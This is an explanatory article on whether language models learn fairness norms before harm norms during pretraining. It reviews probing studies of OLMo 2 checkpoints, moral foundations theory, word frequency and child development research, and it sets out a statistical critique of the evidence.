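# Do language models acquire fairness norms before harm norms during pretraining?

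## What does it mean for a language model to acquire a fairness norm or a harm norm?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. During training it picks up grammar, geography, and some grasp of right and wrong, though nobody teaches it these separately. A trained model can usually tell a description of a theft from a description of a purchase, and it is more likely to finish a sentence about the theft with "wrong" than with "fine". Researchers can test copies of a model saved at different points in training to see whether it acquires fairness norms, which forbid cheating and unequal treatment, before harm norms, which forbid hurting others.

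No known study shows that language models acquire fairness norms before harm norms during pretraining. The closest direct test, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), looked for both norms in 37 copies of a small model and found them readable almost at once, with differences too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The likelihood that fairness norms come first depends heavily on what counts as acquiring a norm.

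### Pretraining and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The developer gathers a very large corpus and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Each adjustment is called a step and is computed over a large batch of text. The Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind, trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 300 billion tokens in total (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*).

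Pretraining does not specifically target morality. If a pretrained model can recognise cheating, it learned to do so because this helped it predict text by people who complain about cheats, excuse them and write novels about them. Deliberate moral instruction mostly comes later, in post-training, the stages that turn the pretrained "base model" into an assistant.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a given step. Anyone who has the checkpoint from step 5,000 can run it and test it like a finished model, so a series of checkpoints works as a record of development. Developers save them as a matter of routine, because a crash would otherwise cost them the whole run. They seldom publish them. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, surveyed the open models of the day and found that most came with final weights and little else, Llama 2 and Mistral among them. The companies behind the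 best-known assistants keep even the final weights of their flagship models to themselves. That leaves a handful of families:

| Family | Developer | Public checkpoints | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 154 per model: step 0, ten more up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps | 300 billion tokens, the whole run |
| Amber | LLM360 | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart | 1.26 trillion tokens, the whole run |
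| OLMo 2 1B, early training | Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) | 37, one every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | the first 76 billion tokens |

The gaps between checkpoints matter more than their number for determining which norm a model acquires first. In OLMo 2 1B, a classifier could already separate moral from neutral words by step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. According to a survey in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), TinyLlama's first public intermediate checkpoint comes at ten billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Either model could have acquired both norms, in either order, before its first available checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which abilities emerge, sampled OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models about every 20 billion tokens, which is also too wide a gap to rule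 out missing both norms' emergence.

The checkpoints in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* are better spaced, but Ai2 made them by rerunning the start of training after it had finished the official model. The two runs began from the same weights but are not identical. The rerun also covers less than 4 per cent of the full run, which used trillions of tokens.

The order in which a model acquires the two norms in a single training run could also be an accident of the random numbers that set its initial weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to resolve ambiguous words, used nine Pythia training runs that differ only in their random seed. If the norms appeared in the same order in all nine, chance would be an unlikely explanation. It would still be unclear whether that order holds in much larger models, because every model family in the table is small by current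 standards.

### The two norms, and what they are not

To compare two norms, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which one a sentence concerns. Much of the work on language models takes this rule from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed in moral psychology. The theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Some versions add a sixth, liberty/oppression. For example, "The man held the boy's head under the water" belongs to care/harm, and "The referee gave the medal to his nephew, who had come fourth" belongs to fairness/cheating.

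Psychologists disagree about whether fairness and harm are separate moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two positions. Pluralists hold that people have several partly distinct moral concerns, while defenders of a harm-based account hold that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. On the harm-based account, the referee did wrong because he hurt the runner who deserved the medal. If that account were true of language models, a model could hardly acquire a fairness norm before a harm norm, because its judgments about fairness would depend on recognizing harm.

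Fairness may also be two norms. Recent revisions of the theory split it into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they earned). Sharing a bonus equally between two colleagues when one did all the work satisfies equality but violates proportionality. A test set that mixes the two could give an onset that matches neither norm's.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) defines norms as shared standards of acceptable behaviour that a community enforces by sanctioning those who break them. Many such norms have nothing to do with morality, such as the rule of manners against interrupting a speaker or the rule of prudence against skipping a safety check. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested whether models treat these differently from moral norms. In all 14 models, the internal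 components that affect moral verdicts contributed the same share to verdicts on manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The models could still name the right standard for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, so they have some idea of which norm is at stake. But an early "moral" signal might reflect only a general sense of good and bad, and a study of fairness and harm has to rule that out.

The word "fairness" has two other uses in writing about AI, neither of which is meant here. One is equal treatment of social groups by the model itself. Biderman and colleagues studied this by retraining the last part of several Pythia runs on text in which they had made most of the pronouns feminine, and a measure of gender bias fell. A model that passes such a test might still not label the referee's conduct as wrong, and one that does label it as wrong might still treat every nurse as a woman. The other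 use is statistical. A bank might require its loan software to approve equal shares of men and women, or to reject applicants who would repay at the same rate in every group. These conditions concern only the software's decisions, so a formula with two coefficients can meet them without any concept of fairness.

The harm norm concerns what the people in a text do to each other. Developers use "harmful content" differently, to mean text that they do not want a model to read or produce, such as instructions for making a weapon, and they use "toxicity" to mean hateful or abusive language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits filters that remove such text before pretraining, one of which is a list of sexual vocabulary, and "guardrail" models that label a sentence safe or unsafe and assign it to a category of harm. These tools sort text by what it might do to a reader or enable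 a user to do. A toxicity filter could therefore flag an obscene compliment that harms nobody and miss the sentence about the boy under the water, which contains no abusive word.

### Four things "acquired" can mean

A claim that a model acquired the fairness norm at step 2,000 could mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before. The table shows what would count as evidence for each, using the examples of the referee and the man in the water.

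| What the model does | Unfair act | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Tells moral words from neutral ones | Its activations differ between "The referee cheated the runner" and "The referee met the runner" | They differ between "The man hurt the boy" and "The man met the boy" |
| Reads moral valence from context | They differ between "He gave the medal to the fastest runner" and "He gave the medal to his youngest nephew" | They differ between "He held the boy's head above the water" and "He held the boy's head under the water" |
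| Judges cases correctly | It prefers "unfair" if the nephew came fourth, and "fair" if the nephew won | It prefers "wrong" if the man was angry, and "fine" if he was teaching a willing boy to dive |
| Acts by the norm | Asked to award the medal, with a hint that the nephew's family will be grateful, it picks the winner | Asked to help the angry man get even, it declines, or suggests something that hurts nobody |

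Most of the sentences come in minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the few words that change the property under test. In the pairs about words, one charged verb is enough to show the moral valence, that is, whether the act is right or wrong. In the pairs about context, no single word is good or bad by itself ("under" and "above" are both neutral, for example), so the model has to combine several words to determine the valence.

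These abilities appear at different times in training. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo 2 1B separated moral from neutral verbs by step 1,000, but reached a comparable threshold on context pairs only around step 5,000, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the pairs were split between training and testing. Those context pairs mix the foundations, so the later estimate applies to moral valence in general, not to fairness or harm separately.

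Judgment may lag further behind because the output layer, which turns a model's internal activations into probabilities for words, is itself still learning. He and colleagues give an example from grammar. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When they fed the same activations through the output layer from the end of training, the preference switched to "are", so the activations already contained information that the model could not yet express. In Pythia this layer reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, at about the same number of tokens as moral words become separable in OLMo 2. An early checkpoint that fails to call the referee unfair may therefore still represent the unfairness.

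A model can also apply one harm rule reliably and another erratically. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about harm, tested post-trained assistants. They satisfied a rule such as "avoid direct personal harm" almost by default, but were erratic with a rule such as "minimise the proportion of humans harmed", which requires comparing outcomes. A researcher who dated the acquisition of a harm norm by the first rule would get an earlier date than one who used the second.

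A model's actions and judgments don't always match. In the moral dilemmas of *Follow the Norm* (2026), three models chose actions that diverged systematically from the reasons they gave. A model can also behave well merely by imitation. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer agent in a group of AI agents that enforced an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. The newcomers that learned the rule best also copied the other agents' meaningless habits, and kept doing so even when it put them at a disadvantage. They had copied the group's behavior without working out which part of it was the norm.

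Action is also hard to test during pretraining because a base model only continues text. It has no settled role in which to award medals or refuse requests, and a tester who asks it to play a referee learns what referees tend to do in the corpus. For most checkpoints, the practical evidence therefore concerns words, context and, with some prompting, judgment.

Any claim about which norm a model acquires first has to use the same criterion for both. If a study counted fairness as acquired once the model used fairness vocabulary, but harm only once the model judged harm correctly, it would find fairness first in almost any model, and that result would not show which norm the model acquired first.

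### How a linear probe works

The evidence about words and context comes mainly from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. Reblitz-Richardson averages these over the tokens of a sentence, so that each layer yields one vector, h, for the whole sentence. The probe computes

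score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. A score above the threshold of zero means "moral" (in the sense of morally charged), and a score below it means "neutral". Take a toy model with only two activations, and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with activations (1, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe labels it moral. One with activations (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and the label is neutral.

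To train the probe, an algorithm converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b over many passes through the labelled sentences until the correct labels become likely. The language model does not change. The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer at each checkpoint and, when comparing norms, for each foundation.

The relevant measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on sentences left out of the probe's training. Guessing gives 50 per cent on average. In a companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trains each foundation's probe on 32 minimal pairs, or 64 sentences. With 2,049 adjustable numbers, a probe can fit almost any labelling of 64 sentences, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training sentences is worthless as evidence. The onset is the first checkpoint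 at which held-out accuracy passes a chosen threshold.

Small test sets make it hard to pinpoint onsets. Eight held-out pairs contain 16 sentences, so a single sentence moves the score by more than six percentage points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. A probe may also detect vocabulary rather than a norm.

Dividing a trained probe's weight vector w by its length gives a unit vector in the space of activations that points from neutral sentences towards, for example, unfair ones. Researchers call this a concept direction. Yu and colleagues compute theirs more simply, by averaging the activations for sentences about fairness, subtracting the average for a contrasting set, and scaling the difference to length one. What a direction represents depends on the contrast used. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts unfair acts with neutral ones, whereas Yu and colleagues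 contrast them with other moral violations or with breaches of convention, so the two "fairness directions" may differ.

The angle between a model's directions for care and fairness bears on the dispute between pluralists and harm-based theorists. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they have nothing in common. In a middle layer of the finished OLMo 2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.26 between care and fairness, compared with an average of 0.013 among six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The directions for the two norms are therefore distinct but related. This counts somewhat against the idea that unfairness is just harm, although different vocabulary in the two sets of sentences could also explain why the directions differ.

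A direction that a probe can read may not affect what the model does. To test this, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along the directions for five moral foundations, and in 68 of 70 cases the answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This links the directions to a model's questionnaire answers, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on a norm, for example by giving the medal to the winner.

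## Why might one norm be learned before the other?

Four factors may affect which norm a model learns first: how often people write about harm and about fairness, whether judgments of fairness depend on judgments of harm, the order in which children develop the two, and how many parts of a sentence a reader has to combine to spot each kind of wrong. The last three suggest, some more strongly than others, that harm norms come first. Word frequency could favor either order, and it is the only factor that gives much reason to expect fairness first. Researchers developed these ideas to explain other things, such as vocabulary learning and adult moral judgment, so applying them to norms in a language model is an extrapolation.

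### Word frequency

A model learning to predict text gains most at first from getting common words right. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured how strongly word frequency affects the order of learning. They trained four small models and tracked 611 words from a checklist of toddlers' vocabulary. At about 200 points in training, they computed each word's surprisal, −log₂ P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave the word in places where it occurred. Surprisal falls as this probability rises. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned the words.

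Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, saw the same pattern in five more training runs and found that models are also less likely to forget frequent tokens. Models learn facts in a somewhat similar way. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used corpus counts of single words, pairs and triples to predict how small Pythia models would come to prefer the right answer to a factual prompt. The counts explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in those learning curves. But in two of the three models, they predicted learning times only modestly better than assuming that every fact is learned at the same time.

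If models learn moral words the way they learn other words, they should learn the norm with the more common words first. Testing this would require counting each norm's words in the pretraining data. The usual starting point is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of English words sorted by moral foundation. Its second version averages about 210 words per category, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, and its care/harm words include "compassion" and "brutality". Simply searching for the words gives inaccurate totals, because "fair" may mean a carnival and "care" may be part of "health care".

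Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, a study of about a million utterances by young children and their caretakers. They extracted roughly 31,000 utterances that contained a dictionary word, grouped them by meaning, and had people judge a sample of 1,371. An utterance counted as moral if at least three quarters of the judges called it moral, and borderline cases had to pass a further check. They labelled each remaining utterance by a vote between its group and its two nearest neighbours in the judged sample.

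The same procedure would work on a random sample of a pretraining corpus, as long as the count covered only the text the model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. No published count of this kind seems to exist. The closest is in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), which counted moral terms in the two datasets used to fine-tune an assistant called Zephyr. "Care" and "caring" were the most frequent. But the count included every use of a term, such as "care" in "health care", and fine-tuning data is weak evidence of what a model was trained on in pretraining.

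Which norm is more common varies across other kinds of text. In the children's speech that Ramezani and colleagues studied, care/harm made up over 95 per cent of moral talk at age one, and fairness/cheating passed 10 per cent only by age six. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, also found care more common than fairness among adults, in 50,961 transcribed snippets from recorders that 542 Americans carried through the day. But in 111,886 Facebook posts, fairness/cheating accounted for 47.5 per cent of the moral content and care/harm for 31.4 per cent. The posts came from people who had signed up through a website about moral psychology, and they may argue about justice more than most people do.

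*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) charted the frequency of 304 moral words in Google Books from 1900 to 2007, but it scaled each word to its own peak year. Its curves therefore show when each word was popular, but not whether harm words outnumbered fairness words. The fairness words also did not rise and fall together.

Web text makes up much of a typical pretraining corpus, so Facebook may be a better guide to it than toddlers' talk. This is the strongest argument for fairness coming first, but it is a guess about corpora that nobody has counted. Even a large difference in frequency might have no visible effect. By step 1,000, OLMo 2 1B has been trained on about 10,000 occurrences of a word that appears five times per million tokens, and about 100,000 of a word ten times as common. That may already be enough to learn both words, which would fit Reblitz-Richardson's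 finding that the foundations became readable at practically the same time.

Learning concepts may also depend less on frequency than learning words does. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 1,270 concepts from creative and qualitative fields. One model labelled texts for a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model tried to work out the rule from the labels. The capability level at which models first succeeded on a concept did not correlate with how often its name occurs in Dolma, a large open corpus. The authors call their frequency measure coarse, and they compared models of increasing capability rather than following one model through training. Still, their result makes it plausible that a model could learn the word "unfair" early and learn to recognise unfairness late.

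It may be more useful to count whole classes of verbs than individual words. Jian and Manning (2026, *Humans and transformer LMs*) tracked a small GPT-2 model across 450 checkpoints and compared verbs of giving ("give", "sell") with verbs of motion ("go", "walk"). The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 steps before they began to differ between verbs in the same class. If verbs of injury behave the same way, the frequency of the whole class would matter more than the frequency of "stab" or "punch".

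### Does fairness depend on harm?

The harm-based account of morality comes mainly from Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, who call it dyadic morality. In their theory, people recognise an act as wrong by matching it to a template of two parties, one who does damage and one who suffers it. Kicking a child fits the template immediately, but a referee's favouritism fits only when the observer thinks of a runner who lost out. A learner that worked this way would learn the harm norm first, or both norms together if it easily identified the victims of unfairness.

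Under Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt's pluralist theory of morality, a language model could learn fairness and harm norms at different times, but the theory doesn't predict which would come first. It holds that each moral foundation evolved in response to a different problem, such as protecting vulnerable children or cooperating without being exploited, and that infants are born with a "first draft" of all of them. A language model has no such draft because it starts from random weights.

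Evidence from people is mixed on whether morality is one thing or several. Yu and colleagues summarise studies that often find several moral dimensions, but these dimensions correlate with one another. In brain imaging, activity for different moral foundations overlaps, though statistical analysis can still distinguish them. Yu and colleagues argue that the separable directions they found inside language models favour pluralism. Those directions show that the concepts differ in a trained model, but not that they developed independently. For example, a model could have separate directions for "aunt" and "sister" even though the concept of an aunt depends on the concept of a sibling.

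A stronger test would be to remove the harm direction from a checkpoint's activations and see whether its fairness judgments become much less accurate, as they should if fairness depends on harm. The examples would need to be chosen carefully, because defenders of the dyadic theory can find a victim in almost any unfair act. A useful case would be a student who copies answers in an exam where nobody's grade depends on anyone else's. If a model without its harm direction still classified this cheating as wrong, that would be some evidence against the dyadic account.

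Dyadic morality is a theory of perception, but a model learns from text, and people don't write down everything they perceive. Ramezani and colleagues found that children say things like "it's not fair" more often than they use "fair" positively. Such a complaint may rest on a feeling of having been hurt, but the words don't mention it. A model could therefore learn to predict the complaint without connecting it to injury, even if the dyadic theory were entirely right about the child.

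### What infants and children do

The early evidence for a harm norm in infancy comes from experiments by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues. Infants watched one figure push a struggling character up a hill and another push it down, then chose between the two figures. Based on such studies, Ramezani and colleagues date the first signs of care to five or six months, when infants preferred the helper. That age is doubtful because a large replication by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, did not find the preference.

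Studies of fairness in infants mostly measure looking time, on the assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them. In Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, 15-month-olds watched someone divide resources between two other people and looked longer at a 3:1 split than at a 2:2 split. Later work found an expectation of equal splits at 10 months but not at 6 or 9, according to *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*.

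The age at which infants first show that they expect fairness seems to depend on how hard the comparison is. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, simplified the task to two cookies and two puppets. Nine-month-olds expected each puppet to get one cookie and noticed when one puppet got both. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* lists a positive result at four months. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?* points out that infants who react to a 2:0 split may still show no reaction to a 3:1 split. With a simple enough test, fairness expectations appear at about the same age as the disputed preference for helpers.

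Looking and choosing are different responses, so comparing the ages at which infants show them is risky. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* describes a choice task for fairness by Geraci and Surian, who showed 16-month-olds a fair and an unfair distributor and let them pick between pictures of the two. *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness* mentions a preference for fair distributors at nine months. Taken at face value, these studies suggest that care appears a few months before fairness, but that gap depends on the result that failed to replicate.

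Findings from older children are more solid but less informative about which norm comes first. Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana studied the moral/conventional distinction, the difference between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that merely break a rule. From about age three, children tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that leaving a coat on the floor would be fine if there were no rule against it. Turiel counts both welfare and justice as moral, so harm and fairness fall on the same side of the distinction.

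Children become willing to give something up for fairness much later. Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe had pairs of children play a game in which one child accepts or rejects a division of sweets, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Four-year-olds already reject offers that give the other child more, but children start to reject offers that give themselves more only at about eight. *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness* cites evidence that children aged two to five know they ought to be fair before they are able to put it into practice. Giving a single "age of fairness" would be misleading, because children expect an equal split years before they will give up sweets for one.

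Evidence from child development is a weak guide to language models, because an infant sees people fall over and wants the cookie that went to somebody else, while a model has only text. Chang and Bergen found that word frequency, the strongest predictor of when models learn words, explained about 1 per cent of the variation in when children learn them. Children learned concrete words earlier, but concreteness made no significant difference to the models. Chang and Bergen also estimate that a child hears about 19 million words in four years. OLMo 2 1B reads more than a hundred times as many tokens in its first 1,000 training steps.

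*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. Adding that order to a forecast based on frequency, concreteness and word class did not improve the predictions. Grammar may be an exception, since Jian and Manning report that GPT-2 begins to learn grammatical skills in the order expected in children. But being hurt, comforted and made to share probably shapes children's moral development more than it shapes their grammar. The child studies are at most a slight reason to expect models to learn care before fairness. They are more useful as a warning to match the difficulty of the two tests before comparing when models learn each norm.

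### Complexity

Consider two sentences:

- "The woman kicked the dog."
- "The woman gave Ana three sweets and Ben one."

A model that has learned that kicking tends to hurt can recognize the harm in the sentence about the dog almost entirely from the word "kicked". The sentence about the sweets has no comparable word. To find it unfair, a model has to attach "three" to Ana and "one" to Ben, compare the numbers, and assume that the children had equal claims. The unfairness disappears if Ana's share changes to one, and it may disappear if she did most of the work. Even 19-month-olds seem to consider effort. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* reports that they find an equal split unexpected when one person worked harder.

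Harm should come first if models learn simple things before combinations of them, which they mostly do. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 54 of 76 composite tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, emerged no earlier than the simpler tasks they combined. The other 22 emerged before at least one of their components. The order of emergence was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when the researchers used a fixed accuracy threshold. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained probes on BERT, an older type of language model, over two million training steps. The probes' accuracy on parts of speech was close to its final level within about 10,000 steps, whereas their accuracy on sentiment and logical inference improved further after 100,000.

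Comparison in particular may be slow to develop. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints on questions such as which of two countries is larger. On seven of nine tasks, a shortcut based on how often the names occur in the corpus best described the answers at every checkpoint from step 200 to step 1,000. Those questions are only loosely similar to the sentence about Ana and Ben, because they require stored facts while the sentence supplies its own numbers. Still, the result suggests that an early checkpoint could get some comparisons right by using name frequency instead of comparing the quantities.

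The complexity argument's weakness is that it applies to sentences, and sentences about either norm can be simple or complicated. "The woman cheated Ben" conveys unfairness with one verb. "The nurse gave the baby the adult dose" has no violent word, and a reader has to combine "baby" with "adult dose" to see the danger. Harm should be learned first only if typical sentences about harm are simpler than typical sentences about fairness. Ramezani and colleagues found a hint of this in children's speech, where younger children's utterances about fairness were longer than those about other moral foundations. Chang and Bergen found that three of their four models learned words later if the words tended to occur in longer passages.

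Simple sentences may also be more common, which makes the effects of complexity and frequency hard to separate. Comparing words that are equally simple but differ in frequency would help. For example, "cheated" and "maimed" each express a moral meaning in one verb, but "cheated" is much more common. A model should learn "cheated" first if frequency determines the order, but learn both at the same time if complexity does.

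### What would count against each hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Predicted order | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | The norm with the more common vocabulary in the corpus; no published count shows which that is | The norm with the rarer vocabulary comes first, or changing the balance of the two vocabularies in the training text has no effect on the order |
| Dyadic morality | Harm first, or both together | A checkpoint judges unfair acts correctly but fails on equally simple harmful ones, or still condemns victimless cheating after researchers remove its harm direction |
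| Moral pluralism | None; the norms may arrive separately | In model after model, fairness judgments appear only once harm judgments have, and collapse without the harm direction |
| Child development | Care/harm slightly ahead | Fairness comes first in several models on tests of equal difficulty |
| Complexity | Harm first in typical sentences; no difference when sentences are equally complex | Models recognise an unequal split before they recognise harm in a single common verb, or one norm keeps its lead after researchers match the sentences for complexity |

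## Which norm becomes readable first inside the model?

Probes have so far provided no good evidence that either norm becomes readable before the other. Only one published test seems to have tracked fairness and harm separately through pretraining. In that test, both norms became readable within the first 2,000 steps, or about four billion tokens, and their order depended on the probe accuracy required to count a norm as readable.

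### The test on OLMo 2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson ran this test on the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 (random weights) to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). The test used 240 minimal pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", with 40 pairs for each of six moral foundations. For each foundation, 32 pairs were used to train the probes and eight pairs (16 sentences) to test them. The table shows probe accuracy at whichever of the model's 16 layers did best.

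| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 68.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Fairness/cheating | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority/subversion | 68.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liberty/oppression | 68.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Sanctity/degradation | 68.8% | 75.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 62.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |

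At step 1,000, the best care probe labelled 14 of its 16 sentences correctly, and the best fairness probe labelled 12. At step 2,000, both had perfect scores. The care probe missed one sentence at step 3,000, and at step 6,000 both had perfect scores again.

### How the threshold decides the order

An onset depends on a chosen level of accuracy, and no level is obviously the right one. Six criteria, applied to the same two rows of the table, give three different answers:

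| Criterion | Onset of care/harm | Onset of fairness/cheating | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 60% | Step 0 | Step 0 | Neither |
| Reaches 70% | Step 1,000 | Step 0 | Fairness |
| Reaches 80% | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Harm |
| Reaches 90% | Step 2,000 | Step 2,000 | Neither |
| Reaches 100% | Step 2,000 | Step 2,000 | Neither |
| Reaches 100% and stays there | After step 3,000 | Step 2,000 | Fairness |

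At a threshold of 70 per cent, fairness comes first, but only because its probe already scored 75 per cent on the untrained model, which had not learned any norms. The score was still 75 per cent at step 1,000, after two billion tokens of training. At 80 per cent, harm comes first, but that result depends on two test sentences at step 1,000. If a probe has to reach 100 per cent and stay there, fairness comes first again, because the harm probe missed one test sentence at step 3,000.

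A researcher who picked the criterion after seeing the table could support any of the three answers. Picking it beforehand would be more honest but wouldn't help much here, because several reasonable criteria give different answers. For moral words in general, Reblitz-Richardson dates the onset by applying a 70 per cent threshold to the average of all 16 layers. Applying the same threshold to the best layer, as in the table, gives fairness a meaningless onset at step 0.

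### Sixteen sentences are too few

At step 1,000, the harm probe gave 14 correct answers and the fairness probe gave 12. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The two probes made six errors in 32 answers. If those errors fell at random, they would split three and three about 35 per cent of the time, and two and four or more unevenly the other 65 per cent. The p-value is therefore about 0.65, which is no evidence of a difference.

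The number of test sentences that would reveal a real difference of this size follows from a textbook formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies of the two probes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.875 and p₂ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.297 / 0.0156, or about 150 independent sentences for each foundation, compared with 16 in the test.

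Even those 16 sentences are not fully independent, because they form eight nearly identical pairs. In the worst case, where the two sentences in a pair are always either both classified correctly or both misclassified, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63 per cent.

The gap between authority and loyalty is harder to dismiss than the others in the table. At step 1,000 the authority probe labelled all 16 sentences correctly and the loyalty probe only 10, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02 on Fisher's test. But six foundations make 15 possible comparisons, and the largest of 15 gaps will often have a low p-value by chance. A simple correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.003. The gap may still be real, because Yu and colleagues also found authority the most strongly separable foundation and loyalty the least in seven finished base models. It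 is not evidence of whether care or fairness becomes readable first, since both scored between authority and loyalty.

The test also split the pairs into training and test sets in only one way. In the related test on context pairs, changing both the split and the probes' random starting weights moved the onset by up to 3,000 steps, which is longer than the whole interval in which care and fairness became readable. The starting weights alone may make some difference. For the pooled probe, which covers all six foundations at once, the paper reports average accuracies of both 76.0 and 73.1 per cent at step 1,000, possibly because the starting weights were not fixed in the run that gave the first figure.

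Reblitz-Richardson came to much the same view. An earlier version of the paper presented the table as a staggered sequence, with authority first, care and fairness next, and the other three foundations last. The revised version attributes this apparent order to "the sampling noise of a 16-example, single-seed test" and claims only that all six foundations stabilise by step 3,000. Its discussion of limitations still uses the phrase "staggered emergence", and a reader who saw only that passage could take the order for an established result.

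### Choosing the best of 16 layers

Each figure in the table is the highest of 16 scores, one per layer, which inflates it. A probe that guesses at random has about a 4 per cent chance of labelling 12 or more of 16 sentences correctly. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 16 such probes would have about a 47 per cent chance of reaching 12, and its score would average 72 per cent. The six scores at step 0 average 69 per cent. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which would explain the slightly lower average.

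Guessing therefore accounts for most or all of what the table shows at step 0, including the 75 per cent for fairness. In the companion paper on how the foundations relate to each other, Reblitz-Richardson reports that the six probes averaged 51 per cent accuracy at step 0, which is chance. The pooled probe did slightly better, at 59 per cent. An untrained model's random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe trained on more sentences may be able to exploit a few repeated words.

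Taking the best layer also makes ties among high scores more likely. If the probe at every layer had a true accuracy of 90 per cent, any one of them would get a perfect score on 16 sentences about 19 per cent of the time, but at least one of 16 independent probes would do so 96 per cent of the time. The tie between care and fairness at step 2,000 could therefore hide a real difference. At that checkpoint the mean accuracy of the six foundations' probes was 87 per cent, well below the scores of their best layers, and it rose to 97 per cent by step 5,000.

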